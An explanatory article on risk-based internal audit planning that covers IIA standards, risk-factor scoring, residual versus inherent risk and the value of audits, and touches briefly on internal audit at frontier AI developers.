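# Risk-based internal auditing: how audit plans rank residual risk, and what that means for rare and severe AI failures

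## What internal audit is and what risk-based planning means

An internal audit team works inside an organisation but independently of its management, and reports to the board of directors on whether risks are under control. Banks, ministries, hospitals and listed companies commonly have one. These teams are small compared with the organisations they examine, so they have to choose what to audit. They usually choose through risk-based internal auditing, in which they rate each part of the organisation by how badly things could go there and how likely that is, then spend most of their time on the riskiest parts.

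The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main body, writes the standards that internal auditors follow. It was founded in 1941 and has more than 265,000 members, according to *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026). Not every organisation has to have an internal audit team, but the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) presents internal audit as a leading practice even where no regulation requires it.

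### What the auditors do, and for whom

An internal audit produces assurance, which is a conclusion, backed by evidence, that governance, risk management and controls work as claimed. The auditors pick an activity, establish how it should run, gather evidence of how it does run (documents, interviews, samples of transactions, tests of their own) and report the difference. They may also advise managers, for instance on setting up a new system, but they do not make managers' decisions, because they would then be auditing their own work. The chief audit executive, who heads the team, proposes an audit plan that lists the audits for a coming period with their timing and resources, and the board approves it.

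Boards need this help because most of what their members know about the organisation comes from the managers they oversee. Members meet a few times a year and hold other jobs, as the IIA observes in its December 2020 briefing *The Three Lines Model*. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal–agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives hold the information and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. The IIA's remedy is a team that answers to the board, has unrestricted access to people and data, and plans its work without interference. The auditors are still on the company's payroll, however, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them.

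An external auditor, usually from an accounting firm such as KPMG or EY, checks whether a company prepared its financial statements in line with an accounting standard. The resulting report is mainly for shareholders and lenders. Internal auditors examine anything that could keep the organisation from meeting its objectives, including factory safety, data protection and fraud, and they write their reports for the board.

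A risk management department, by contrast, works for management. It helps colleagues find and reduce risks, and its head, the chief risk officer, tells the board how large those risks are. According to Schuett, the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report, which may, for example, rely on a flawed method for rating risks.

Testing an AI model is different from auditing the company that develops it. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, runs a model through realistic autonomous tasks, it learns what the model can do. An internal auditor at a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) would study how the company decides which tests to run, whether the people interpreting the results also built the model, and whether the company keeps its promise to pause when its safety measures fall short. AI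 researchers often use "internal audit" for any audit by a company's own staff, including tests of models, which causes confusion. Schuett reserves the term for the independent team that reports to the board, which is what it means in corporate governance.

The IIA arranges these roles in its Three Lines Model, which began as the "Three Lines of Defense". The first line is the managers who run operations. They own the risks, and they design and operate the measures against them. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk, compliance and quality, who support, monitor and challenge the operating managers but are still part of management. The third line is internal audit, which stands outside management and reports to the board. The institute issued a revised version on July 8, 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the core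 structure unchanged. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks objects that the new description of the second line, "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", fits the finance department and the information security team as well as it fits risk managers. He also doubts that any board would decide anything differently because of the model. His objection is a good reason to question the boundary between operating managers and specialists. It is a much weaker reason to question the boundary around management as a whole, which audit planning relies on, because nobody can be independent of management while doing management's job, as the IIA said in substance in 2020.

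### The vocabulary, in one company

Suppose a company makes ice cream in two factories and delivers it to supermarkets. A batch carrying the bacterium Listeria could reach the shops. The company pasteurises its mix, logs temperatures and swabs its machines. Each of these is a control, meaning a measure meant to make a harmful event less likely or less damaging. A recall procedure is also a control, because it limits how many people eat the contaminated ice cream, even though it doesn't prevent the contamination.

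Inherent risk is the risk that would exist if management did nothing about it. Suppose that without controls a company would have a one-in-ten chance each year of shipping a contaminated batch, which would cost it €10 million in recalls, lawsuits and lost sales. The expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause, here €1 million a year. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied. If the controls cut the chance to one in 500, the expected loss falls to €20,000 a year. The board's risk appetite is the amount of risk it is willing to accept. If it accepts a chance of up to one in 200 a year, the residual risk is within the limit.

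The company keeps its risks in a risk register, a list with a rating and an owner for each. The one-in-500 figure in the Listeria entry is the recorded residual risk, and it may rest on controls that nobody independent has tested. If the temperature probe on the pasteuriser has drifted unnoticed by a few degrees, the register still shows one in 500 while the real chance may be one in 50. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (second edition, 2025) tells auditors to estimate inherent and residual risk separately for a related reason. Managers tend to think in terms of residual risk, whereas auditors have to consider whether the controls meant to produce it are well designed and actually operate.

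Auditors also need a list of everything they could audit, called the audit universe. Each item on it is an auditable unit, meaning a process, system, team or risk area that could be the subject of one audit, such as a factory, the delivery fleet, payroll or the ordering software. The list can include critical suppliers if their contracts give the company a right to audit them. Risks and units do not match one to one. Listeria concerns both factories, the fleet and the dairies that supply the milk, while payroll alone carries risks of error, fraud and leaked personal data.

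### The external auditor's formula

External auditors use some of the same words for something narrower. They worry about a material misstatement, an error in the accounts large enough to influence the people who rely on them. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing one. The standard model splits it into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

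Inherent risk here is the chance that an item in the accounts would contain a material misstatement if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests then miss it. The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them. Detection risk depends on how much testing the auditor does, so the auditor picks a target for audit risk and solves for the detection risk it permits. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.5:

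detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The tests may therefore miss a material misstatement at most one time in eight. If the auditor learns that the controls do not work at all, control risk rises to 1 and the permitted detection risk halves to 0.0625, so the auditor must test more. With strong controls and a control risk of 0.2, the auditor could accept a detection risk of about 0.31 and test much less.

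For an internal auditor, inherent risk covers any threat to the organisation's objectives. Internal auditors typically rate a threat's impact and likelihood separately, then combine the two ratings by methods that vary between organisations. The external auditor's formula includes size only through the threshold above which a misstatement is material, so errors of €2 million and €200 million count the same if both exceed it. The closest equivalent to residual risk in that formula is inherent risk multiplied by control risk, 0.4 in the example, which is the chance that a misstatement occurs and the company's controls miss it. An internal auditor's ranking usually has no equivalent of detection risk, although an internal audit can also overlook a broken control.

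Writers on internal audit sometimes mix external and internal auditors' definitions of risk. The NC State ERM Initiative's *Internal Audit and Risk Oversight*, a university centre's summary of older IIA guidance, defines inherent risk as external auditors do, in terms of misstated information, but residual risk as internal auditors do, in terms of events. It then includes advice to look hard at areas with a large gap between the two, which only makes sense if both terms measure the same thing.

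### From rotation to ranking

Internal auditors once commonly worked by rotation, visiting each department and branch in turn every few years. This covers every unit and doesn't depend on anyone guessing where the problems are. But auditors spend as much effort on the stationery budget as on the treasury. If the ice cream company has 30 auditable units and time for ten audits a year, auditors working by rotation visit each factory once every three years, even if its temperature probes start failing in the meantime.

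Risk-based planning gradually replaced rotation from about the 1990s, as companies began to keep risk registers that auditors could start from. The IIA's 2017 standards, which preceded the current ones, already called for a risk-based plan and a documented risk assessment at least once a year. In its 2025 guide, the IIA accepts that auditors cannot review every area in every cycle and shows how a risk rating can set the interval between audits. Auditors might review a high-risk unit at least every 12 to 18 months, a moderate-risk unit every 19 to 24 months, and a low-risk unit every 25 to 36 months or not at all. Some organisations drop fixed intervals and reassess their risks continuously.

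Some audits are still done on rotation. Regulators in industries such as financial services require certain audits at minimum intervals even where the inherent risk is low. The IIA acknowledges that these audits compete for staff with audits that rank higher on risk, and suggests, among other things, doing no more of them than required. Older guidance summarised by the NC State ERM Initiative also kept some rotation, advising auditors to periodically include some lower-risk items to make sure the risks have not changed. Otherwise, a mistaken low rating can last indefinitely, because auditors who might correct it don't examine the area.

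Standard 9.4 of the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards sets the current rule for audit plans. Auditors have had to conform to the Standards since 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA, the institute's British and Irish affiliate. The chief audit executive must create a plan that supports the organisation's objectives and base it on a documented assessment, made at least annually, of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks. The assessment draws on input from the board and senior management and on the chief audit executive's own understanding of how the organisation governs itself and manages risk.

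The standard also requires the chief audit executive to consider the full range of services that internal audit has agreed to provide, and to plan work that helps to evaluate and improve governance, risk management and control. They must consider covering information technology governance, fraud risk, the compliance and ethics programmes and other high-risk areas, identify the people, money and technology the plan needs, and update the plan promptly when the organisation changes. If the plan leaves out an assurance audit of a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must explain why to the board and senior management. The executive must also explain to them the effect of scarce resources on coverage, any conflicting requests for audits, and any limits on scope or access to information. The board must approve significant changes to the plan.

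Standard 9.4 prescribes a process for assessing risk but no scoring formula. It also does not settle whether "high-risk" refers to inherent or residual risk, and practitioners disagree about this. A chief audit executive can document the assessment and consult everyone but still assign auditors to the wrong areas.

The ice cream company could easily do so. Suppose late deliveries cost it €60,000 every year. Ranked by expected loss, they come ahead of Listeria, which is recorded at €20,000, so the auditors go to the delivery fleet. But if the real chance of a contaminated batch in any year is one in 50, the expected loss is €200,000 and the auditors should have gone to the factory. The company can hardly tell from its own history which figure is right. It has a 96% chance of shipping no contaminated batch in twenty years if the risk is one in 500, and still a 67% chance if the risk is one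 in 50. Frontier AI developers have a harder time estimating such risks, since some of the failures they most need to prevent have never happened anywhere. The question is whether sending auditors to the areas ranked riskiest reduces harm, and whether it still does when the worst harms are rare.

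## How a risk-based audit plan is built, step by step

The IIA's 2025 practice guide describes how auditors build a risk-based plan, from first reading the organisation's strategy to revising the finished plan. Unlike the Standards, the guide is optional, and the IIA expects auditors to adapt it. The stages overlap in practice because several auditors may work on different ones at once.

### Learning the organisation and listing what to audit

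Auditors start with documents such as the strategic plan, the organisation chart, board minutes, the risk register and earlier audit reports. They then talk to board members, executives, the people who do the work and sometimes regulators. The IIA recommends informal contact as well as formal interviews, since employees may mention in passing a problem they would not raise in a meeting. Workshops help auditors identify fraud risks and emerging risks, which are hard to find any other way.

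The auditors use this knowledge to draw up the audit universe or revise last year's. The IIA advises them to follow the structure management already uses. Some audit teams also check their list for omissions against the organisation chart in the personnel system. The Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013, revised in 2025) suggests that auditors at banks with more than $10 billion in assets also consult sources such as the general ledger and the bank's process for approving new products.

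Auditors also have to decide how finely to divide the organisation. If the ice cream company treats each factory as one auditable unit, the pasteuriser shares a rating with the canteen and the loading bay, and a factory that is mostly low-risk may get a low rating. The Federal Reserve asks banks to make sure that a low rating for a whole unit does not obscure a higher-risk element inside it. Smaller units reduce this problem, but they give auditors more units to rate each year.

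Management has already rated the risks in the risk register, but the IIA advises auditors to rely on those ratings only after they have checked them and concluded that the organisation manages risk effectively. *Risk-based Auditing*, a guide for the British public sector from the Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), written under earlier standards, describes how auditors at Shropshire Council did their own risk assessment wherever a register was not mature enough to use. CIPFA also advises auditors to compare what managers say about their controls with what recent audits found, since the two may contradict each other.

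### Three ways to assess the risks

The IIA describes three approaches, which auditors can combine.

In the specific risk approach, auditors meet the managers of each auditable unit, list the risks to that unit's objectives, and rate each risk for impact and likelihood. They then combine the ratings into a score for the unit. This bottom-up method produces a lot of detail, so auditors often use it to plan a single audit, but it becomes cumbersome for a whole organisation. The IIA's example has eight risks with two ratings each, which makes 16 ratings per unit, or 480 for a company with 30 units.

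The risk-by-process approach uses business processes as the auditable units. Auditors and managers map the key risks to each process, work out which processes matter most to the organisation's objectives, and judge how well management handles the risks in them. The processes with the highest residual risk go into the plan first. The approach suits risks that cross departments. At the ice cream company, an order passes through sales, the warehouse and the delivery fleet, and an auditor who looked at each department separately could miss an error in the handover between them.

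Auditors who plan for a whole organisation commonly use the risk factor approach. They choose a few conditions that tend to accompany problems in any unit, such as complexity or weak supervision, and rate every unit on each condition instead of listing individual risks. This top-down approach needs far fewer ratings, six per unit in the IIA's example, but auditors can give a factory a high score without having identified anything that could go wrong there.

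Real plans mix these methods. The Texas Water Development Board's *Fiscal Year 2026 Internal Audit Plan* (2025) lists nine factors, including financial activity, staff changes, potential for fraud and legislators' interest in a programme. The board's auditors used likelihood and impact to turn such factors into an overall score for each activity. Auditors at the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles considered operational, reputational, financial and legal impact, along with complexity, recent change and the design of controls, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Internal Audit Plan* (2025). Neither plan includes the resulting scores, so readers cannot tell whether the chosen audits ranked highest.

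### A risk-factor score, worked by hand

The IIA's example of the risk factor approach uses six factors, each rated from 1 to 5. Two concern impact: the loss or material exposure (money at stake, number of transactions, reliance on computer systems) and strategic risk (reputation, regulation, importance to the strategy). The other four concern likelihood: the weakness of the control environment, the complexity of the work, the time since the unit's last review, and management's level of concern. Auditors multiply each rating by its weight, add up each group, and then add the two subtotals.

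| Factor | Weight within its group | Unit 1 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or material exposure | 50% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Strategic risk | 50% | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Impact subtotal** | | **1.5** | **5** | **3.5** |
| Control environment | 35% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Complexity | 35% | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance coverage (time since last review) | 20% | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Management awareness | 10% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
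| **Likelihood subtotal** | | **1.75** | **4.55** | **2.9** |
| **Total** | | **3.25** | **9.55** | **6.4** |

For Unit 4 the sums are:

impact = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5

likelihood = 0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.75 + 1.4 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.55

total = 5 + 4.55 = 9.55

For Unit 1 they are:

impact = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

likelihood = 0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.75

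total = 1.5 + 1.75 = 3.25

Totals range from 2 to 10. On the IIA's key, a total of up to 4 is low, 4.1 to 6.5 is moderate, 6.6 to 8.5 is high, and above 8.5 is very high. Unit 4 is therefore very high, Unit 5 moderate and Unit 1 low.

The score rises with the time since the last review. A unit gets 1 if it was reviewed within the past year and 5 if it has not been reviewed for four years, or three years where the impact is high or the risk concerns compliance. Reviews by regulators and by specialists within management count too. This keeps a little of the old rotation in the ranking. If Unit 5 goes four years without a review and nothing else changes, its coverage rating rises from 2 to 5, which adds 0.6 to its total and moves it from moderate to high, at 7.0. Unit 1 gains only 0.4 after the same period and stays low, at 3.65. The factor therefore brings auditors back to units near the edge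 of a band, but it may never bring them back to a unit they have rated low on everything else. Unlike the other factors, it reflects how out of date the auditors' knowledge of a unit's risk is, rather than the risk itself.

Management awareness is a more questionable factor. A unit gets a 5 if its managers have a specific worry, a 2 if they have no specific concerns, and a 1 if they can demonstrate that they control the risks. It is reasonable to raise the score when a manager reports a problem. But a factory manager who trusts a faulty temperature probe also has no specific concerns, so the factory scores 0.3 lower than one whose manager has noticed the fault. The effect is small because the factor carries only a tenth of the likelihood weight, and the control environment factor might offset it, since that factor covers how closely managers monitor performance. Still, management awareness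 gives slightly lower priority to areas where managers do not know that they have a problem.

### How control ratings change the level

The total in that example includes the quality of controls, so it is neither purely inherent nor purely residual risk. The IIA's other worked example, for the specific risk approach, is meant to separate the two. It has its own six invented units and eight risks.

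Auditors first rate impact from 1 to 5. For financial losses, 1 means less than $1 million, 3 means $5 million to $10 million, and 5 means more than $25 million. The scale also has regulatory and operational criteria, so a forced shutdown counts as a 5. Auditors then rate likelihood from 1 to 5 and add all 16 ratings together. A total of up to 32 is low, 33 to 45 is moderate, 46 to 59 is high, and 60 or more is extreme.

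Next, the auditors rate each unit's controls as adequate, needing improvement or inadequate. An adequate rating requires clear owners for the risks and managers who fix the problems auditors find. Controls need improvement if some work but many are undocumented or unmonitored, and they are inadequate if they are badly designed, erratic or missing. The auditors then set a residual risk level for the unit.

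| Unit | Total score | Inherent level used in the last step | Controls | Residual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 (moderate) | Moderate | Need improvement | Moderate |
| 2 | 35 (moderate) | Moderate | Adequate | Low |
| 3 | 36 (moderate) | Moderate | Inadequate | Moderate |
| 4 | 51 (high) | High | Need improvement | High |
| 5 | 49 (high) | Low | Adequate | Low |
| 6 | 27 (low) | Extreme | Need improvement | Extreme |

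In the first four rows, only adequate controls lower the risk level. Units 1 and 3 both stay moderate, although one has some working controls and the other has poor ones or none. This is cautious and probably sensible, since controls that nobody monitors may have stopped working.

The last two rows appear to contain a mistake. Unit 5 scored 49, which is high, but enters the final step as low, while Unit 6 scored 27, which is low, but enters as extreme. An auditor who copied those levels into a real schedule would visit the wrong unit. A more serious problem is that the likelihood scale includes controls. A likelihood of 5 requires complex work and ineffective controls, while a 1 or a 2 requires effective controls. Effective controls therefore lower the supposedly inherent score, then lower the residual level again through the control rating. This double counting may partly explain Unit 2's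 low residual level.

An organisation can avoid this by rating likelihood as if it had no controls. For example, in the *Revised Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Internal Audit Plan* (2025), the Texas General Land Office's auditors rated inherent impact and inherent likelihood, calculated inherent risk from the two, and only then used the strength of controls to reach a residual score. Whichever method auditors use, the IIA asks them to write down why they chose a residual level, particularly when their judgement departs from the calculated rating. There are separate disputes over whether the residual level should decide the order of audits at all and how such scales treat rare disasters.

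Scoring can also introduce smaller errors. *Internal Audit*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS), warns against counting one risk under several headings. A breach of money-laundering rules is a legal, financial and reputational risk at once, and a unit that scores for all three will get more audits than its risk warrants. ICAS says auditors can never know that their assessment is correct, because it is subjective. But they can apply the method consistently and justify each rating, so that the board's audit committee can compare and challenge the ratings.

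### Who else is already checking

An area with a high residual rating may not need an internal audit if someone else, such as the compliance department, the external auditor or a regulator, is already examining it. The Standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with these providers and consider relying on their work.

The usual tool is an assurance map, a table that sets the organisation's significant risks against everyone who checks them. The IIA's *Coordination and Reliance* (2025) is a separate guide to this work, and the institute supplies a blank map with it. The ice cream company's map might look like this:

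| Risk | Operating managers | Specialists within management | Outside bodies | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeria in a shipped batch | Log temperatures | Swab machines weekly | Food inspector visits yearly | Four years ago |
| Payroll errors | Check payments | Reconcile accounts monthly | External auditor tests a sample | Last year |
| Failure of the ordering software | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Never |

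The payroll row shows duplication, so the auditors could leave payroll out this year. The ordering software row shows a gap. The listeria row has three entries, but they provide little assurance if they all depend on the same thing. If the operating managers read temperatures from the faulty probe and the inspector mainly reads their logs, the company is counting one check as two. The map is therefore reliable only if the auditors know what each check consists of.

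Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors should evaluate another assurance provider before relying on its work. The evaluation covers the provider's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications and methods, and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. If the provider falls short, auditors can retest its work or do their own. The chief audit executive must document the reasons for relying on any provider and remains responsible for the conclusion. These requirements matter most for specialists within management, who are often the cheapest source of assurance but lack the independence that the board pays its auditors to provide.

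### From ratings to a list that fits the year

The residual level can now set how often auditors visit. Suppose the ice cream company rates 6 of its 30 units high, 10 moderate and 14 low. Even at the longest intervals that the IIA suggests for these levels, which are 18, 24 and 36 months, it needs:

6 ÷ 1.5 + 10 ÷ 2 + 14 ÷ 3 = 4 + 5 + 4.7 = 13.7 audits a year

The auditors have time for ten audits. If they drop the low-rated units, they need only nine, which leaves one audit for surprises. The IIA's guide allows this, but banks have less freedom. The Federal Reserve notes that banks with fixed audit cycles commonly audit all their units over three or four years, and it expects them to audit high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months.

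The intervals only work if the ratings are spread out. If the company rated 24 of its units high, those alone would need 16 audits a year. ICAS therefore expects auditors to calibrate a new formula until the results look realistic, and gives 80% of units at high risk as an example of an unrealistic result. Calibration makes sense when a formula overstates risk, but a team can also adjust its thresholds until the high-risk list fits its staff, which hides from the board that it has too few auditors to cover the high-risk areas.

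The next step is to count the hours available for audits. The IIA starts from 2,080 hours a year for each full-time employee, which is 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. The chief audit executive deducts leave, training, meetings, quality reviews and time lost when people resign. Chief audit executives contribute few hours to the audits, because managing and supervising often takes about 80% of their time. They also set aside hours for checking whether managers fixed the problems found in earlier audits, and for unexpected requests. The remaining hours are for new audits.

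Audits can take up well under half of an audit team's total hours. Delgado (2025), in *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan*, budgets 3,066 available hours for two auditors at Texas Woman's University, compared with 4,160 on the IIA's starting figure. About 960 go to operations and professional development, which includes the university's risk assessment, 300 to investigations and unscheduled requests, and 180 to follow-up. That leaves about 1,630 hours for seven audits, or about 230 each. The proportions are similar at a much larger organisation. The U.T. System's *Audit, Compliance, and Risk Management Committee* (2026), the papers for a meeting of the University of Texas regents, budgets 188,000 hours for 110 full-time staff and outside contractors. Assurance work gets 37%, advice to managers 20%, required and other activities 15%, and running the audit offices and their own initiatives 28%.

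Follow-up can continue for years. The Texas General Land Office's plan includes eight follow-up reviews, the oldest for a 2019 audit of information security. The plan has only four audits for the year, one of which a contractor will do, and three advisory projects.

Skills limit the list as much as hours do. An accountant with 230 spare hours may not be able to audit the ordering software, even if that audit is high on the list. The IIA asks the chief audit executive to compare the skills the planned audits require with those the staff have, and to fill the gaps through training, hiring, outside contractors or a guest auditor from elsewhere in the organisation.

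When the list is still too long, auditors drop the lowest-ranked audits. CIPFA describes how the London borough of Newham gave each proposed audit a number of days and a priority in its 2013 plan. An audit of how the council commissioned services got 30 days and top priority, because a failed change of strategy there could harm services across the borough. Newham did not audit low risks, but it kept a list of the excluded topics and reviewed it every year. CIPFA, however, like the older IIA guidance, advises auditors to keep some coverage of lesser risks.

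### Audits that the law requires

An audit plan includes some audits regardless of their risk ranking because a law or regulator requires them. At Texas Woman's University, two of the seven audits are mandatory, one on purchasing compliance and one on investments. If each takes an average share of the time, more than a quarter of the audit hours are committed before the auditors consider any risks.

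The IIA suggests keeping such audits to the minimum scope, spreading them over a longer plan, such as three years, and relying on other assurance providers where the law permits. The auditors can then adjust their short-term plans more often to prioritise significant risks.

Auditors must also decide how to score a unit that the law requires them to audit. They could override its score and put it on the schedule, or score it as if no law applied. ICAS points out that the second approach shows the board how much other work the requirement displaces. If the ice cream company must audit its pension scheme every year, and the scheme's own score would justify an audit every three years, the law adds two audits in each three-year period. The board can then ask for more staff or raise the matter with the regulator. Delgado lists risk-based and required audits separately. The Texas Water Development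 Board puts both under one heading, so only a reader who knows the law can tell them apart.

### Draft, approval and revision

The draft plan should show the board what would go unaudited. Besides the required explanation of any high-risk gaps, the IIA recommends giving the reason for choosing each audit, the share of hours held in reserve, and the audits that would come next if the team had more staff. The last item lets the board see which risks a larger budget would address. TxDMV lists six alternative projects, including an audit of how the department monitors its contracts. It also tells its board that the auditors cannot address every key process and risk.

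According to CIPFA, Shropshire Council graded possible audits from 1, "must do", to 4, "do not do". Its auditors completed every audit graded 1 and as many graded 2 as they had time for. They reported the 4s to the council's audit committee, which then had to seek assurance directly from the managers concerned. This assurance is weaker than an audit because the managers are vouching for themselves, but it means someone still asks about the areas the auditors skip.

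Before the board sees the draft, the chief audit executive discusses it with senior managers, often one at a time. They may know of a merger or a new computer system that the auditors have overlooked, and they can ask why their requests are missing. The IIA wants the plan to reflect the managers' relevant comments and wants the managers to support carrying it out. The danger is that managers will persuade the auditors to leave out their own departments. Documenting the reason for every exclusion offers some protection.

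The board then approves the plan. At the University of Texas, each institution's internal audit committee approves its own plan, and a committee of the regents considers the combined one. If an organisation has no board above its executives, the Standards let its head or senior management take the board's place. At the Texas General Land Office, the elected land commissioner, who runs the agency, signs the plan together with the chief clerk. By signing, they confirm that resources are adequate to cover the identified risks "in a reasonable time". This makes them answerable for the size of the audit team, although the agency being audited is their own.

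An approved plan becomes outdated as risks change. A yearly risk assessment is the minimum, and the IIA advises organisations in fast-changing conditions to update the plan every six months, every quarter or even every month. Many organisations keep a multi-year plan in which only the current year is firm. The IIA recommends planning that year in some detail, reviewing it at least quarterly, and treating the later years as provisional. In a rolling plan, auditors assess risk continuously and change the next audits whenever the assessment changes. An acquisition, a new law, a change of system or an alarming discovery during another audit could move a unit up the list.

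Flexibility also makes it easy to postpone an awkward audit repeatedly. The IIA therefore asks the chief audit executive, the board and senior management to agree in advance which changes are significant enough to need approval, such as cancelling or postponing an audit of a significant risk. If a change cannot wait for the next meeting, the chief audit executive should inform the board immediately and get formal approval as soon as possible. The Federal Reserve likewise expects banks to report every deferred or cancelled high-risk audit to the audit committee. That expectation does not cover the audit of a unit wrongly rated low-risk, however long the auditors postpone it.

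## Which measure of risk should decide where auditors go

Recorded residual risk is accurate only if the controls behind it work. Writers on internal audit disagree about how auditors should account for this when planning, and the choice of measure can reverse the order of an audit plan. Some rank auditable units by residual risk, some by inherent risk, and some give weight to the gap between the two.

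### Residual risk, inherent risk or the gap between them

The IIA favours residual risk, advising in its 2025 guide that internal audit adds the most value "where the highest residual risk exists". The case for this is that controls are part of the organisation. If auditors ranked a bank's vault as though it had no door, they might return to it every year while the bank lost money on badly checked loans. The IIA qualifies its advice for mature and highly regulated organisations, where others may already check some high-risk areas enough.

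David Griffiths, a retired internal auditor who has written a series of guides to risk-based auditing, recommends the opposite in *Compiling a Risk and Audit Universe*. He tells auditors to concentrate on high inherent risks rather than residual ones, because residual scores already take account of the controls the auditors will check. Auditors can still ignore a risk that falls within the board's appetite even without controls, or one that the organisation has decided to accept. In *Three views on implementation*, Griffiths expects some familiar audits to disappear as a result, such as those of petty cash and the staff social club.

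According to ICAS, a few audit departments rate only inherent risk and leave out the control environment. Similarly, in external audits, the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, wants assurance that controls are adequate where inherent risk is high.

Griffiths calls the inherent risk score minus the residual risk score the "control score". The higher it is, the more important the control. If a risk scores 20 without controls and 4 with them, the control score is 16, and the organisation depends heavily on those controls. Griffiths uses inherent risk to decide which audits to do, and the control score to decide which controls to test hardest within an audit.

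The IIA once recommended using the gap to choose audits as well. The *Risk Assessment Workshop* slides from SIGMA, a joint initiative of the OECD and the European Union, reproduce the IIA's older Practice Advisory 2010-2. Under that guidance, an audit plan would normally focus on unacceptable current risks that management must act on, the control systems the organisation relies on most, areas with a large difference between inherent and residual risk, and areas with very high inherent risk.

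Auditors who use all four criteria are less likely to overlook an important unit than those who use one. But the criteria overlap, and the IIA did not rank them. If 20 units meet at least one criterion and the auditors have time for ten audits, they still have to choose among them. The NC State ERM Initiative, summarising the same guidance, explains that auditors should report separately to the board any risks they leave out of the plan. Most often these are high inherent risks that remain largely unchanged after controls. Auditors checking controls have little to examine in these cases, so reporting the risks to the board is a sensible alternative.

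### What an audit adds

Recorded residual risk is a circular guide to where auditors should go, because it takes for granted what auditors are supposed to check. Marks, in *Enterprise Risk Management and the Internal Audit Plan*, points out that managers' risk assessments assume that the controls work, and that auditors who find otherwise almost always surprise the organisation's leaders. In comments on a draft of the Global Internal Audit Standards, Griffiths says that internal auditing has always been about verifying controls. If auditors rank units as though every control works, they will postpone checking the controls the organisation depends on most. The IIA advises auditors to validate management's risk assessment first, but this only partly solves the problem, because they can find the assessment process sound without testing the individual controls.

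It helps to ask what an organisation gets for the cost of an audit. Auditors do not reduce risk themselves. They give managers and the board information, which reduces harm only if someone then acts differently. Decision theorists call this the value of information: a fact is worth as much as it improves the decision that follows, and is worth nothing if the decision would have been the same without it. For an audit of controls, a rough formula is:

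value of audit = chance of finding an unknown control failure × chance that managers then fix it × loss avoided − cost of audit

Suppose the ice cream company has time for one more audit and must choose between two units. Unit A is its payment system. Without controls, fraud and error would cost €100,000 a year. Two people must approve each payment, and software matches invoices to orders, so the risk register lists a residual risk of €5,000. Nobody independent has tested these controls. The auditors think there is a 20% chance that the controls do not work at all, for instance because the two approvers share a password and someone has switched the software to test mode.

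Unit B is an old cold store. Without controls, breakdowns would ruin €40,000 of stock a year. A backup generator cuts the expected loss to €30,000 a year, and auditors have confirmed this by testing. The board has accepted this loss because a new cold store would cost more than it would save.

If managers fix 80% of the failures that auditors report, the value of auditing the payment system, before costs, is:

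0.2 × 0.8 × (€100,000 − €5,000) = €15,200

If the audit costs €10,000, the company gains €5,200 on average. In four cases out of five, the auditors will find that the controls work and the company will avoid no losses. In the fifth, the avoided losses will more than cover the cost of all five audits. This assumes that auditors always notice a total failure. If they miss one failure in four, the audit's average value before costs falls from €15,200 to €11,400.

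At the cold store, there is almost nothing left to find out. Even if there is a 2% chance that the earlier test was wrong and the generator does not work, another audit is worth only:

0.02 × 0.8 × (€40,000 − €30,000) = €160

The cold store costs the company far more than the payment system does on paper, and a loss of €30,000 a year may be a good reason to look for a cheaper repair. But a second audit would not help, because everyone already knows about the problem. The company needs an engineer or a decision to keep bearing the loss.

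The gap is useful because it is the most that an audit could save in a year. By the formula, an audit saves that much if the controls have failed completely. The more the auditors doubt the controls, the more likely the company is to save that amount. Ranking by the gap alone therefore works well if auditors are about equally unsure of the controls in every unit. Ranking by inherent risk also puts the payment system first, but only because the controls there are supposed to remove most of that risk.

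The figures so far cover a single year. A control failure may last longer if no one looks for it, so an audit that ends it early could avoid several years of losses. Staff paid the wrong salaries would probably complain within a month, with or without an audit. A weak control against Listeria might go unnoticed for years because most batches would be safe anyway. If two units have the same annual loss, auditors should therefore prefer the one where a failure would stay hidden longer.

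### Adjusting residual risk for doubt

Another response to the circularity is to keep ranking by residual risk but to correct the recorded figure. Marks describes how Andrew MacLeod did this as chief audit executive of Brisbane City Council. MacLeod started from the level of risk in the council's own assessment and then considered how likely the controls behind it were to fail. Marks illustrates the method with three areas:

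| Area | Inherent risk | Recorded residual risk | Confidence in controls | Adjusted residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer credit | 300 | 50 | 90% | 75 |
| Inventory valuation | 200 | 50 | 80% | 80 |
| Investments | 150 | 50 | 70% | 80 |

The controls for customer credit are supposed to remove 250 of its 300 points of inherent risk. The auditors are 90% confident in those controls, so they subtract only 225 points, which leaves 75. Customer credit ranks first of the three areas on inherent risk but last after this adjustment. The three areas tie on recorded residual risk.

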